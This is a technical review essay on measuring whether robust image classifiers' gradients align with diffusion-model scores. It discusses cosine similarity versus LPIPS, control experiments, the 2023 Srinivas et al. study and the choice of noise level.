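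The classifier and the diffusion model may also make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same images. In that case, an imperfect classifier can have a cosine above ρ, the value a perfect classifier would get. With ρ = 0.8, a measured cosine of 0.8 is compatible with any true alignment between 0.28 and 1.

Unfortunately, nobody can measure ρ directly for photographs, because the true score is unknown. One way to estimate it is to train two diffusion models independently and compare them with each other. If both have cosine ρ with the truth and their error directions are e₁ and e₂, the cosine between them is

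c = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)(e₁·e₂)

With independent errors, the last term is close to zero and ρ is about √c. Two references that agree at 0.64 would each have a cosine of about 0.8 with the truth. (If one is better than the other, c is the product of their two cosines and √c is the geometric mean.)

Independence is a strong assumption, because two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same images, will probably smooth over the same details. If their error directions have a positive cosine with each other, √c overestimates ρ. Suppose that cosine is 0.5. An agreement of 0.64 then implies ρ² = (0.64 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.28, so ρ is only 0.53. If the errors have a cosine of 0.64, ρ is zero and the agreement comes entirely from shared error.

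Splitting the training data removes one source of shared error, but not errors that come from the architecture or the training method. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) used split data when comparing the images that pairs of models generate from the same noise. A trained score can also differ greatly from the empirical score, which is the exact score of the blurred training set. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports angles of 22° to 43° between the two for CIFAR-10 at low noise, which correspond to cosines of 0.93 to 0.73.

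### Cosine against LPIPS

Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with scores using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, rather than the cosine. They plotted 1 − LPIPS so that higher values mean greater similarity.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, a metric for comparing two photographs. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network, such as the classifier AlexNet, and takes the activations at several layers. At each position, it scales the activations to unit length across the channels. It then weights the channels, squares the differences between the two images' activations, averages over positions and sums over layers.

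The team collected 484,000 human judgments on 64 × 64 patches. In the main test, people saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts and changes of contrast. Across six test sets, choices based on activations from three ordinary classifiers, without further tuning, matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for choices based on squared pixel differences. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time.

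That is good evidence that LPIPS beats pixel differences on photographs. It doesn't extend to gradient images, because the judgments covered distorted photographs and the outputs of image-processing programs. A gradient has positive and negative entries, often tiny, which have to be mapped to the range of an ordinary picture before a network like AlexNet can process them sensibly. If they are divided by the largest entry, a single extreme pixel can turn the rest of the picture grey. Clipping the extremes first gives a different picture, and so a different LPIPS value.

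Rescaling either direction by a positive factor does not change the cosine, but adding a constant to every entry does, so one should compute the cosine before converting the directions to images. For example, suppose two perpendicular gradients have entries that average zero and have a typical size of 0.1. Adding 0.5 to every entry of both, so that zero displays as mid-grey, raises their cosine from 0 to 0.96.

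Cosine similarity and LPIPS can give different results for blurred images. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so a small pixel difference is equivalent to a high cosine. Zhang and colleagues point out that blurring changes an image a lot to the eye but only a little in squared pixel distance. In the 1/k² image described earlier, deleting the finest 80% of the spatial frequencies leaves about 75% of the energy, and the cosine with the original is still 0.87, although LPIPS should show a clear difference.

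Two finely patterned directions can look the same and still have a cosine of −1. For example, if the gradient of the log-density consists of alternating columns of +1 and −1, shifting it by one pixel reverses every sign. LPIPS would probably rate the two pictures as much more similar than the cosine does, but a step along the shifted gradient would lower the log-density as fast as possible.

Researchers can use LPIPS to estimate whether people would find a gradient similar to a score, and the cosine to check whether the gradient points uphill on the density. LPIPS has no theoretical chance level like the cosine's 1/√d, so researchers have to measure one.

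### Controls

The simplest control is a permutation test, which shuffles the images and compares the gradient at one image with the score at another. This keeps the smoothness of both vectors and any fixed pattern they share, and breaks only the link between gradient and image. *Gamma Mixture Modeling for Cosine Similarity in Small Language Models* (2025) describes permutation tests as a common way to judge cosine similarities, and notes that estimating the rare high values takes a lot of data. It also helps to shuffle within classes as well as across them. If gradients of horse pictures match the scores of other horse pictures as closely as they match their own, the alignment reflects something that horse pictures have in common.

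Shuffling can't show whether the alignment has anything to do with the class, but one can test this by keeping the image and using the conditional score of a wrong class. In the earlier example with two classes and 100 uninformative pixels, a gradient that only moves the uninformative pixels towards their means has a cosine of 0.999 with the score of the correct class A. Its cosine with the score of class B is 0.99, so the alignment has nothing to do with the class. The perfect classifier's gradient has much smaller cosines, 0.05 with the score of A and −0.15 with the score of B, but they have opposite signs.

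An edge map is a less obvious control. The score estimate at a clean image x points along D(x, σ) − x, which is the negative of what the denoiser removes from x. Because the image contains no added noise, the denoiser can only remove parts of the picture that could have been noise, which are probably mostly edges and fine texture. For example, if a crude denoiser replaces each pixel in the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 with the average of itself and its two neighbours, D(x, σ) − x is zero except at the edge, where it is +1/3 on the dark side and −1/3 on the bright side.

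If images were Gaussian with mean zero and variance S(k) at spatial frequency k, the ideal denoiser would multiply each frequency by exactly S(k)/(S(k) + σ²). The difference D(x, σ) − x, which is proportional to the score, would then be the image with each frequency multiplied by −σ²/(S(k) + σ²). About 1% of a component would remain where S(k) is 100 times σ², and 99% where S(k) is a hundredth of σ². For images with most of their power at low frequencies, the score would therefore be a sharpened outline of the image with its sign reversed. A trained denoiser preserves edges much better than this linear filter, so the resemblance of its score to an edge map is inferred, not established.

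A classifier whose gradient only traced edges could then align with the score without having learned anything else about the density. This could happen in practice, because researchers have deliberately trained classifiers towards edge-like gradients. The control has to keep its signs, because a gradient that softens edges would have a positive cosine with such a score, and one that sharpens them would have a negative cosine.

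To find out how much alignment remains once the edges are accounted for, remove the component along the edge map m from both vectors and take the cosine of what is left:

[cos(g, r) − cos(g, m) cos(r, m)] / √[(1 − cos²(g, m))(1 − cos²(r, m))]

Suppose the gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the reference and 0.5 with the edge map, and the reference has a cosine of 0.6 with the edge map. The numerator of the partial cosine, controlling for the edge map, is then 0.3 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0. The edges therefore account for all of the alignment, even though 0.3 is more than sixteen times the white-noise standard deviation for CIFAR-10.

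## The 2023 comparison of robust classifiers with diffusion scores

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to explain why robust classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients. They argue that robust training mainly removes a classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead off the data manifold, leaving a gradient that points along the manifold. To test this, they measured a gradient's alignment by its similarity to a diffusion model's score. They presented the study as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023.

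### Why off-manifold robustness would align gradients

Take an image x on the manifold and add a small random perturbation u. Call the part of u that is perpendicular to the manifold u_off. A model f with a single output is off-manifold robust if this part causes little of the change in the output, that is, if the following ratio is small:

ρ₁ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²], where u is Gaussian noise

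A second ratio gives the share of the gradient's squared length that is perpendicular to the manifold:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖², where P projects a vector onto the tangent directions

By Theorem 1 of the paper, the two ratios are equal in the limit of small noise. For small noise u, the output changes by ∇f·u. If each entry of u has variance σ², the mean of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². The normal part of the noise changes the output only through the normal part of the gradient, so its mean squared effect is σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². Dividing the second mean by the first cancels σ² and leaves ρ₂.

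For example, let the manifold be the horizontal axis of a plane and let f = 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (3, 1), and its vertical component accounts for a tenth of its squared length. Vertical noise gives the output a variance of σ², and noise in both directions gives it a variance of 10σ², so ρ₁ is also 0.1. For larger perturbations, the result depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

The theorem adds little, because a gradient is already a list of sensitivities. The more substantive claim is that robust training lowers ρ₁, which isn't obvious because the usual training methods penalise sensitivity equally in all directions.

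Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for it. The first is that the training objective combines the penalty with a term that rewards correct labels on real images. These images lie on the manifold, so the classifier has to stay sensitive to some changes along it. Neither term rewards sensitivity off the manifold, so the penalty can remove it without making the labels less accurate. If this argument is right, accuracy should fall once training starts to reduce sensitivity along the manifold as well.

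The second argument concerns linear models. If we fit f(x) = w·x with a penalty on the length of w, the best w is a weighted sum of the training images. If those images all lie in a linear subspace, so does w, and a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace does not change f(x). Neither argument is a proof for deep networks, and the paper lists the lack of a rigorous explanation among its limitations.

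The researchers also distinguish the data manifold from a "signal manifold". If some pixels, such as the background, are independent of the label, a Bayes optimal classifier has zero gradient at those pixels. They hypothesize that people find a gradient meaningful if and only if it lies on the signal manifold, and so highlights only the parts of the image that discriminate between classes. They acknowledge that some datasets have no label-independent pixels. With many diverse classes, even the background may carry information about the label.

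### Design

The team trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with four methods. The first penalised the squared length of the input gradient. The second, the smoothness penalty, penalised changes in the output when noise was added to the input. The third, which the paper calls randomized smoothing, trained on noisy images, and the fourth was adversarial training with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The team varied each method's strength from almost nothing to far too much and plotted the mean and range over ten random seeds.

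The comparison also used further ResNet-18 models trained adversarially on ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images, and downloaded adversarially trained models for full-size ImageNet. The scores came from the publicly released denoisers of Karras and colleagues, with σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.2 for ImageNet-64. These values were chosen beforehand because they gave the best-looking scores. Similarity was measured as 1 − LPIPS.

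| Data | Classifier gradient | Diffusion score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main results | Plain sum of all ten logit gradients | Unconditional |
| CIFAR-10, supplementary figure | Logit of the predicted class | Conditional |
| ImageNet-64 | Logit of the predicted class | Conditional |
| ImageNet | Logit of the predicted class | Conditional, for the image shrunk to 64 × 64 |

To measure robustness on and off the manifold, they trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 to compress each image to 128 numbers and reconstruct it. They took the tangent directions to be those in which the reconstruction moves as the 128 numbers change. They then perturbed each image by a fixed distance, either along these directions or perpendicular to them, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed.

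### Results

With little or no robustness regularisation, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were more sensitive to perturbations off the manifold than along it. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily until it was below on-manifold sensitivity, which stayed roughly constant. With still stronger regularisation, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply, as expected from the first argument.

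With every training method, the similarity between gradient and score rose gradually with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, and then declined. Similarity also rose with robustness on ImageNet and ImageNet-64. On ImageNet-64, where the team trained some excessively robust models, both accuracy and similarity eventually fell. Pictures of the gradients were consistent with these results, showing noise at low robustness, recognisable objects near the peak, and less resemblance to the score at high robustness.

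Srinivas and colleagues conclude that robustness falls into three regimes, which they call weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive. They suggest that robustness benchmarks should stop treating more robustness as always better, and that the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier is the right upper limit.

The rise is consistent with the theory, but Theorem 1 doesn't explain the decline. Both of its ratios are independent of the gradient's overall size. Shrinking a classifier's sensitivity by the same factor in all directions doesn't change the gradient's direction, so its alignment with the manifold stays the same. The drop in similarity must therefore have another cause, such as the gradient turning within the manifold towards directions that carry little information about the class.

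A separate experiment tested the signal manifold. The team placed a handwritten digit and a fixed letter "A" one above the other, in random order, in a 56 × 28 image. Only the digit determined the label, so the letter was a distractor. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper for the signal manifold, though the task is very simple. The CIFAR-10 measurements instead use the data manifold, which includes the background.

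### How much of the gradient lies along the manifold

A classifier's off-manifold sensitivity can drop below its on-manifold sensitivity while most of its input gradient still lies off the manifold. The tangent space has 128 dimensions and the space perpendicular to it has 3,072 − 128 = 2,944. A random perturbation of fixed length spreads over all the dimensions available to it, so for small perturbations its mean squared effect is proportional to ‖P∇f‖²/128 along the manifold and to ‖∇f − P∇f‖²/2,944 off it. When these are equal, 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold, the same share as for a random vector. For half of the squared length to lie along the manifold, an off-manifold perturbation would have to change the output only about a fifth as much as an on-manifold one of the same length.

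Projecting the gradient itself is more informative. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues did this in their workshop paper *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2023), which shares an author with the NeurIPS study. They divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by the length of the whole gradient. For a random vector, this ratio is about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the dimension of pixel space.

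The best-controlled dataset consists of digits produced by a generative model, so the 10-dimensional data manifold in the 1,024-dimensional input space is known exactly. The fraction of the gradient's length that lies along this manifold averaged 0.31 for a standard classifier and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.1 by chance. As fractions of squared length, these are roughly a tenth and just under a half. Robust training clearly helps, but even in this easy case about half of a typical robust gradient's squared length is still perpendicular to the manifold.

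Bordt and colleagues also tested how the tangent share of an explanation relates to human perception. Participants judged the tangent part of an explanation more meaningful than its normal part in all 580 comparisons. When they compared different explanations of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangent share in 315 of 458 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, participants judged which method better highlighted the object, and they chose the one with the larger average tangent share in 217 of 253 comparisons.

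The two studies don't quite agree about standard classifiers on CIFAR-10. Bordt and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient's tangent share was above chance on every dataset. The NeurIPS study found that classifiers were more sensitive to perturbations off the manifold than along it, which would put the tangent share below chance if the perturbations were small. But they may have been too large for the gradient to predict their effect. The classifiers also differed, since Bordt and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on images that had already passed through an autoencoder.

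### The score as a proxy

Srinivas and colleagues write that a classifier's gradient should ideally be compared with that of the Bayes optimal classifier. They don't have that classifier, so they use the conditional score, on the grounds that both "lie on the same data manifold". This is a weak reason, because sharing a manifold doesn't make one direction a good substitute for another. Two unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional tangent space have a cosine similarity of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

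The better reference is in the appendix of the same paper, where the proof that Bayes optimal gradients lie on the signal manifold starts from the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. The background cancels in this difference but not in the conditional score alone, so a classifier that ignored the background perfectly would look less similar to the conditional score than one whose gradient also traced the background. Ganz and colleagues had already used the score difference as a "ground-truth" gradient in 2022, and the NeurIPS study used both a conditional and an unconditional denoiser for CIFAR-10, so the subtraction was possible. The score difference also has problems, since the two scores are almost identical at low noise.

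The paper acknowledges that it captures alignment with the Bayes optimal classifier only approximately, because the researchers "do not have access to a better proxy". The label "Bayes-aligned" for the middle regime is therefore an interpretation of their finding that these models are accurate, relatively insensitive off the manifold, and most similar to the score.

The paper's second justification is an energy-based interpretation of the logits. This suits the ImageNet comparisons much better, because they compare a single logit's gradient with the conditional score. Under this interpretation, a rising similarity would be evidence that the logits of robust classifiers come to resemble log-densities, not that their probabilities approach the true ones.

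### The summed logits on CIFAR-10

The main CIFAR-10 results are harder to justify because they use a plain sum of logit gradients, which would need probability weights to be an unconditional score. Srinivas and colleagues call the sum one of two "principled" comparisons, and report no qualitative difference when they instead used the predicted class's logit gradient and a conditional denoiser.

This agreement is partly expected, because the conditional and unconditional scores are nearly the same for an image that clearly belongs to one class. The reference therefore hardly changed, although a single classifier gradient replaced the sum of ten.

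The sum of the logits combines the network's learned features in proportions set by its random starting weights. Each logit is the product of its class's weight vector and the network's final features, plus a constant. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss's derivatives with respect to those weights sum to zero over the classes. Ordinary gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can shrink that sum but keeps its proportions the same.

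If the gradient of such a combination becomes more similar to the score as robustness rises, just as the gradient of the predicted class does, then 1 − LPIPS is probably responding to something that all of a robust network's features share. Smoothness and the object's outline are obvious candidates. The study didn't compare each gradient with the score of a different image or with the conditional score of a wrong class, either of which would have helped to settle this.

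*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that on 32 × 32 images, LPIPS has boundary artefacts that can hide real effects unless the images are first enlarged to 224 × 224. The NeurIPS paper doesn't mention enlarging its CIFAR-10 gradients, which adds uncertainty to its LPIPS results.

On full-size ImageNet, the gradient and the score have different resolutions. A standard input has 224 × 224 pixels, but the score is for a 64 × 64 copy, which has only 8% as many numbers. Enlarging the score adds no fine detail. A gradient that resembles white noise has about 8% of its squared length in the directions that such a score can represent, which caps its cosine similarity at about 0.29. A smooth gradient loses much less of its squared length. Shrinking the gradient instead would average away much of the noise that distinguishes standard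 models from robust ones. The same upward trend appears on ImageNet-64, where the resolutions match, which suggests that the mismatch did not create the result.

### Later work

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison since, with cosine similarity or any other measure. The result that the gradients of robust classifiers resemble diffusion scores therefore rests on one paper, one family of denoisers and one similarity measure, which was designed for photographs.

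The most closely related paper, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), compares internal representations instead of gradients. It measures how similar the features that a Karras-type CIFAR-10 denoiser computes for a set of images are to those of adversarially robust classifiers from a public collection. More robust classifiers had features more similar to the denoiser's. These classifiers also tend to be more accurate on clean images, which could explain the trend by itself, so the analysis includes their similarity to a standard classifier for reference. The finding is consistent with the 2023 result, but two networks can group images similarly and still have unrelated input gradients.

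Other researchers have measured gradients without using scores. *Persistent Classification* (2024) projects gradients onto component vectors extracted from the dataset and compares their lengths before and after projection, much as Bordt and colleagues do. *GradCheck* (2024) uses cosine similarity, but between a classifier's gradients at consecutive steps of image generation. This shows whether the gradient is stable between steps, but not whether it is correct.

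In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) trained a single network to model noisy images and labels jointly. Its classifier gradient equals the conditional denoiser's output minus the unconditional one's, divided by σ². They interpret this gradient as the detail that the denoiser recovers from a slightly noisy image when it also receives the class label. The equality holds by construction in their network, so it can't show whether ordinary robust classifiers have the same property.

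*DiffAug* (2024), by Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, offers a different explanation of aligned gradients. They add noise to an image, denoise it in one step, classify the result, and differentiate the log-probability with respect to the noisy image. By the chain rule, this gradient is the classifier's own gradient multiplied by the derivative of the denoiser. For an ideal denoiser, that derivative is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, divided by the noise variance σ². The multiplication stretches the gradient along the directions in which those images differ most. For example, if two pixels vary independently across those images and the first has a hundred times the variance of the second, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes one that points along (1, 0.01).

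Sastry and colleagues judged the resulting gradients by eye, found that they looked meaningful, and attributed this to the denoiser's derivative. Comparing these gradients with scores from the same diffusion model would give a result that is hard to interpret, because a high similarity could come from the denoiser rather than the classifier.

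## Choosing the noise level

Each score is defined at a particular noise level, but most classifiers take clean images. In the 2023 study, the scores were for CIFAR-10 images with added noise of σ = 0.5, and only some of the classifiers had trained on noisy images. Lowering σ makes the noisy data more like the clean data, but trained scores are less accurate at low noise, so researchers have had to choose an intermediate level.

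### Clean, smoothed and noisy-input classifiers

A clean classifier gives the probability p(y | x₀) of a class for a clean image x₀. A smoothed classifier averages these probabilities over noisy copies of its input x:

∫ p(y | x′) N(x′; x, σ²) dx′

The noisy-input posterior treats x as an image that already contains noise. The label depends on the clean image and not on the noise, so the posterior averages the clean probabilities over the images that x could have come from:

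p(y | x; σ) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | x) dx₀, where p(x₀ | x) = p(x₀) N(x; x₀, σ²) / p(x; σ)

The integrals for the smoothed classifier and the noisy-input posterior contain the same Gaussian, but the posterior's also weights each image by how common it is. The posterior therefore averages over likely clean originals of x, while the smoothed classifier averages over neighbours of x, almost none of which look like photographs. Only the noisy-input posterior satisfies the score-difference identity at noise level σ.

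The earlier example with one-number images shows the difference. The only images are −1 and +1, σ is 0.5, and the noisy value is 0.3. The noisy-input posterior of class +1 is 0.917. A clean classifier that assigns every positive number to class +1 is right about both images, but its smoothed version gives that class a probability of 0.73, because adding noise to 0.3 produces a negative number 27% of the time.

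Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, use both kinds of average to study classifier guidance, which adds a classifier's gradient to the score while a diffusion model generates an image. They write the exact guidance term as an average over likely originals. But to explain why classifiers trained on noisy images have smoother gradients, they prove a bound for the average over neighbours. If a loss never exceeds C in absolute value, its smoothed version has a slope of at most about 0.8C/σ. The proof doesn't strictly apply to classifiers trained on noisy images, because they approximate the noisy-input posterior rather than the average over neighbours.

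The posterior is smooth for a different reason. Each of the two scores is a mean clean image minus x, divided by σ², so the score difference is

∇ log p(y | x; σ) = (E[x₀ | x, y] − E[x₀ | x]) / σ²

If every image lies within R of the origin, then both means do too, and the gradient has length at most 2R/σ². *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) uses a bound of this kind.

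The formula also shows that the reference is only loosely tied to a clean classifier's input gradient. It uses only the classifier's probabilities for real images, which determine how much each original counts towards E[x₀ | x, y], and doesn't include the gradient. Two clean classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every real image therefore imply the same noisy-input posterior, even if their input gradients are unrelated.

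### A perfect classifier with a cosine of 0.29

Suppose each image has two features. Class A is centred on (1, 0.2) and class B on (−1, −0.2), and the two classes are equally common. Within each class the features are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second feature differs much less between the classes but is more informative, because its class means are two standard deviations from zero, while the first feature's are only one standard deviation from zero.

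For classes like these, the log-odds of A against B is twice the sum of each feature times its mean in class A, divided by its variance. That gives 2x₁ + 40x₂, so the perfect clean classifier's gradient points along (1, 20) at every image. Noise adds σ² to both variances, and the score difference then points along

(1/(1 + σ²), 0.2/(0.01 + σ²))

At σ = 0.5, the reference direction is (0.80, 0.77), and its cosine with the clean classifier's gradient is 0.73. At σ = 2, the direction is (0.20, 0.05), and the cosine is 0.29. The cosine falls even though the classifier and the reference are both perfect, because the noise hides the small second feature and a classifier of noisy images has to rely mostly on the first.

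Smoothing the clean classifier does not help. Its output depends only on x₁ + 20x₂, so its average over nearby inputs does too, and the gradient still points along (1, 20).

The table compares three linear classifiers on this problem. The attack can move an image by a distance of 0.3 in any direction.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Cosine, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
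|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect for clean images | 98.7% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Perfect for images with noise of 0.5 | 88.2% | 78% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Uses only the first feature | 84.1% | 76% | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The perfect clean classifier ranks first at σ = 0.1 but last by a wide margin at σ = 2, behind a classifier that makes more than ten times as many mistakes on clean images. A high noise level favours robust classifiers because the reference is the gradient of a classifier that classifies noisy images.

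A standard network may have a lower cosine than a robust one at a single σ for at least two reasons. Its gradient may point in directions unrelated to the data, in which case the cosine should stay low at every noise level. Or the gradient may follow small features that predict the class but disappear under the noise, in which case the cosine should rise as σ falls.

The example also suggests why, in the study by Srinivas and colleagues, similarity to the score peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined. Three classifiers, each perfect for images at one noise level (0, 0.5 or 2), have cosines of 0.73, 1 and 0.87 with the reference at σ = 0.5, which is the same rise and fall. With the reference at σ = 2, the cosines are 0.29, 0.87 and 1, so the peak moves to the classifier for the noisiest images. If this is what happened in the study, the location of the "Bayes-aligned" regime depends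 partly on the researchers' choice of σ. The analogy is loose because the study compared logit gradients with plain scores rather than score differences. It can be tested, though, since the peak should move towards more robust classifiers as σ increases.

### Where to evaluate the score

A score is defined at every point, so the researcher also has to choose where to evaluate it. The obvious choice is the clean image x, where the classifier's gradient is taken. Srinivas and colleagues apparently did this, since they give the formula (D(x, σ) − x)/σ² and don't mention adding noise.

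The formula is valid at a clean image, but a trained denoiser may be inaccurate there. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.5 · √3,072, or 28 units, and this varies by only about 0.35 between images. A clean image has no noise, so it is unlike anything the denoiser was trained on at that level.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Score Jacobian Chaining*, which uses a diffusion model of images to build three-dimensional objects. They took a denoiser trained on photographs of faces and gave it a clean picture of an orange blob on a grey background, with σ set to 6.5. They expected it to blend the blob into a face, but the update produced sharp artefacts and moved the picture further from the faces. When they added noise first, the denoiser turned the blob into part of a face. The original picture was neither noisy nor a face, so this one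 demonstration probably overstates the problem for clean photographs like those the denoiser was trained on.

The remedy is to average the score over many noised copies of x. The score at a single copy x + n includes the term −n/σ², which points back towards x and has a length of about 111 at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This term averages to zero, so we can omit it and average (D(x + n, σ) − x)/σ² instead. It also cancels in the difference between two scores if both denoisers receive the same noisy copy.

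Yeh and colleagues describe the result as an approximation to the score at the higher noise level √2σ. Averaging the blurred density over noised copies would blur it a second time, raising the total noise variance to 2σ². But their method averages the logarithm of the density, and that average is never more than the logarithm of the averaged density. The method therefore gives the gradient of a lower bound on log p(x; √2σ), which can differ from the gradient of log p(x; √2σ) itself.

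For Gaussian classes, the score is linear in x, so averaging it over noised copies of x gives exactly the score at x for level σ, rather than √2σ. In the two-feature example, where σ = 0.5, the averaged score difference has a cosine of 0.73 with the clean classifier's gradient, while the score difference at √2 · 0.5 has a cosine of 0.55. It is safer to label an averaged score with the σ used to compute it.

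Averaging over noisy copies gives the denoiser inputs like those it was trained on, but the result describes the score on a shell 28 units from the image rather than at the image itself. The best option is to compute the reference both ways, with averaging and at the clean image. If the two directions nearly agree, the choice matters little. If they differ, either the denoiser is behaving oddly on clean input or the true score changes a lot between the image and the shell. In either case the comparison depends on which method the researcher chose, and the researcher should report it.

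Evaluating the classifier on the noised copies too would remove the mismatch, but this only makes sense if the classifier can handle noise.

### What noise does to classifier gradients

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two identical networks to label 64 × 64 photographs of celebrities as female or not. They trained one on clean images and the other on images with noise from all 400 steps of a diffusion process. As noise increased, the clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the steps. If pixels run from −1 to 1, as is usual, the quarter mark corresponds to σ ≈ 0.55, which is about the level that Srinivas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

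A classifier trained on clean images also gives erratic gradients on noisy ones. *GradCheck*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, compared such a classifier with a noise-trained one on synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports balls. On noisy images, the clean-trained classifier was right 26.65% of the time, barely above chance, and the noise-trained one 64.1%. During image generation, the clean-trained classifier's gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular, while the noise-trained classifier's kept a high cosine similarity. Guidance with the noise-trained classifier produced the intended ball in 96.88% of 64 images, against 15.63% with the clean-trained one.

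In the same study, more stable gradients did not always produce more correct images. Passing the clean-trained classifier's gradients through Adam, an optimisation method that averages gradients over steps and rescales them, made them more stable, but the share of correct images stayed at 15.63%. With the noise-trained classifier, Adam combined with a denoising step made the gradients even more consistent, but the share of correct images fell to 78.13%.

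The 2025 study measured sensitivity instead of the cosine. It took two versions of an image with the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths, and divided the distance between their gradients by the distance between the images. The clean-trained network was far more sensitive than the noise-trained one. However, this measure depends on the gradients' length as well as their direction, so multiplying every logit by ten would make a classifier ten times as sensitive without changing any prediction.

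A correct gradient should also change direction as the noise level changes. In the two-feature example, the perfect references at σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 are 30° apart. It is reasonable to expect the direction to be stable between neighbouring steps, but a gradient that keeps the same direction at all noise levels is probably wrong at most of them.

Both studies also tried denoising the noisy image in one step before passing it to the clean-trained classifier. In the 2025 study, this restored most of the accuracy and made the gradients less sensitive, though not as stable as those of the noise-trained network. Adding a long moving average then produced better guided images than the noise-trained classifier did, as measured by image quality within the target class. But this approach, like the method of Sastry and colleagues, is flawed for a comparison with scores because the gradient passes through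 the denoiser, so any alignment may come from the diffusion model.

### How researchers chose the level

Srinivas and colleagues chose σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.2 (25% and 60% of the full pixel range) based on how the resulting scores looked.

This is arguably circular, because the study's outcome, LPIPS, is itself meant to reflect how pictures look. Robust gradients look more like objects than standard gradients do, so a good-looking score will probably be more similar to the robust ones, whichever classifier is closer to the truth.

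The researchers fixed the noise levels before they ran the LPIPS experiments. This rules out the worst version of the problem, which would be trying several levels and keeping the one with the best result. But the choice still wasn't neutral, because the criterion they used to choose the levels was close to the outcome they measured.

The result is still informative despite this objection, because choosing a good-looking score cannot make robust gradients resemble it, and the similarity rose gradually under several different training methods. But the result supports a narrower claim, that robust gradients resemble the score at the noise level where the score looks best to people. It is unknown whether robust gradients also resemble the score more than standard gradients do at σ = 0.1.

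Ganz and colleagues also chose their noise level by looking at pictures. They took the target gradients for their classifiers from a single diffusion step t with medium noise. The score difference had little to do with the particular image at high noise, and it looked meaningless at low noise, where the two scores nearly coincide. Their choice is less circular because their main outcome, accuracy under attack, doesn't depend on how the targets look.

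Ganz and colleagues' assumption that noise barely changes log p(y | x) is harder to defend, because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. At the centre of class A in the two-feature example, the log-probability of A is almost exactly 0 for the clean classifier and −0.14 for the noisy-input posterior at σ = 0.5, but the noisy-input gradient is about 160 times as long as the clean one, and the cosine similarity between them is only 0.73. Their training loss does not depend on gradient length, but the error in direction still affects it.

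Neither group reported how its main results vary with the noise level. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* does so for a related method, which uses a diffusion model's internal features to train robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attacks of 8/255 was 64.30% at σ = 0.05, 64.09% at 0.1, 64.07% at 0.25 and 63.91% at 0.5, compared with 63.35% without the features, so the choice of level barely matters there. This is not evidence that the same holds for gradients, since features and scores are different quantities, but four extra training settings were enough to answer the question for features.

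### A sweep with a positive control

The sweep takes less compute for gradients because the classifiers under test don't need to be retrained. Their gradients at the clean images stay the same, and only the reference changes. On CIFAR-10, a reasonable range would be σ = 0.05 to σ = 2, with logarithmically spaced levels. The researcher should publish the whole curve for every classifier, along with the chance level at each σ, because the score's smoothness changes with the noise.

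A low cosine is hard to interpret unless some classifier is known to achieve a high one. The natural positive control is a classifier trained on noisy images that also receives σ as an input. If its training succeeds, it approximates the noisy-input posterior, so its log-probability gradient should match the score difference at the same noisy image and σ. One of the four training methods in the 2023 study used noisy images, but the study evaluated it like the others rather than as a positive control.

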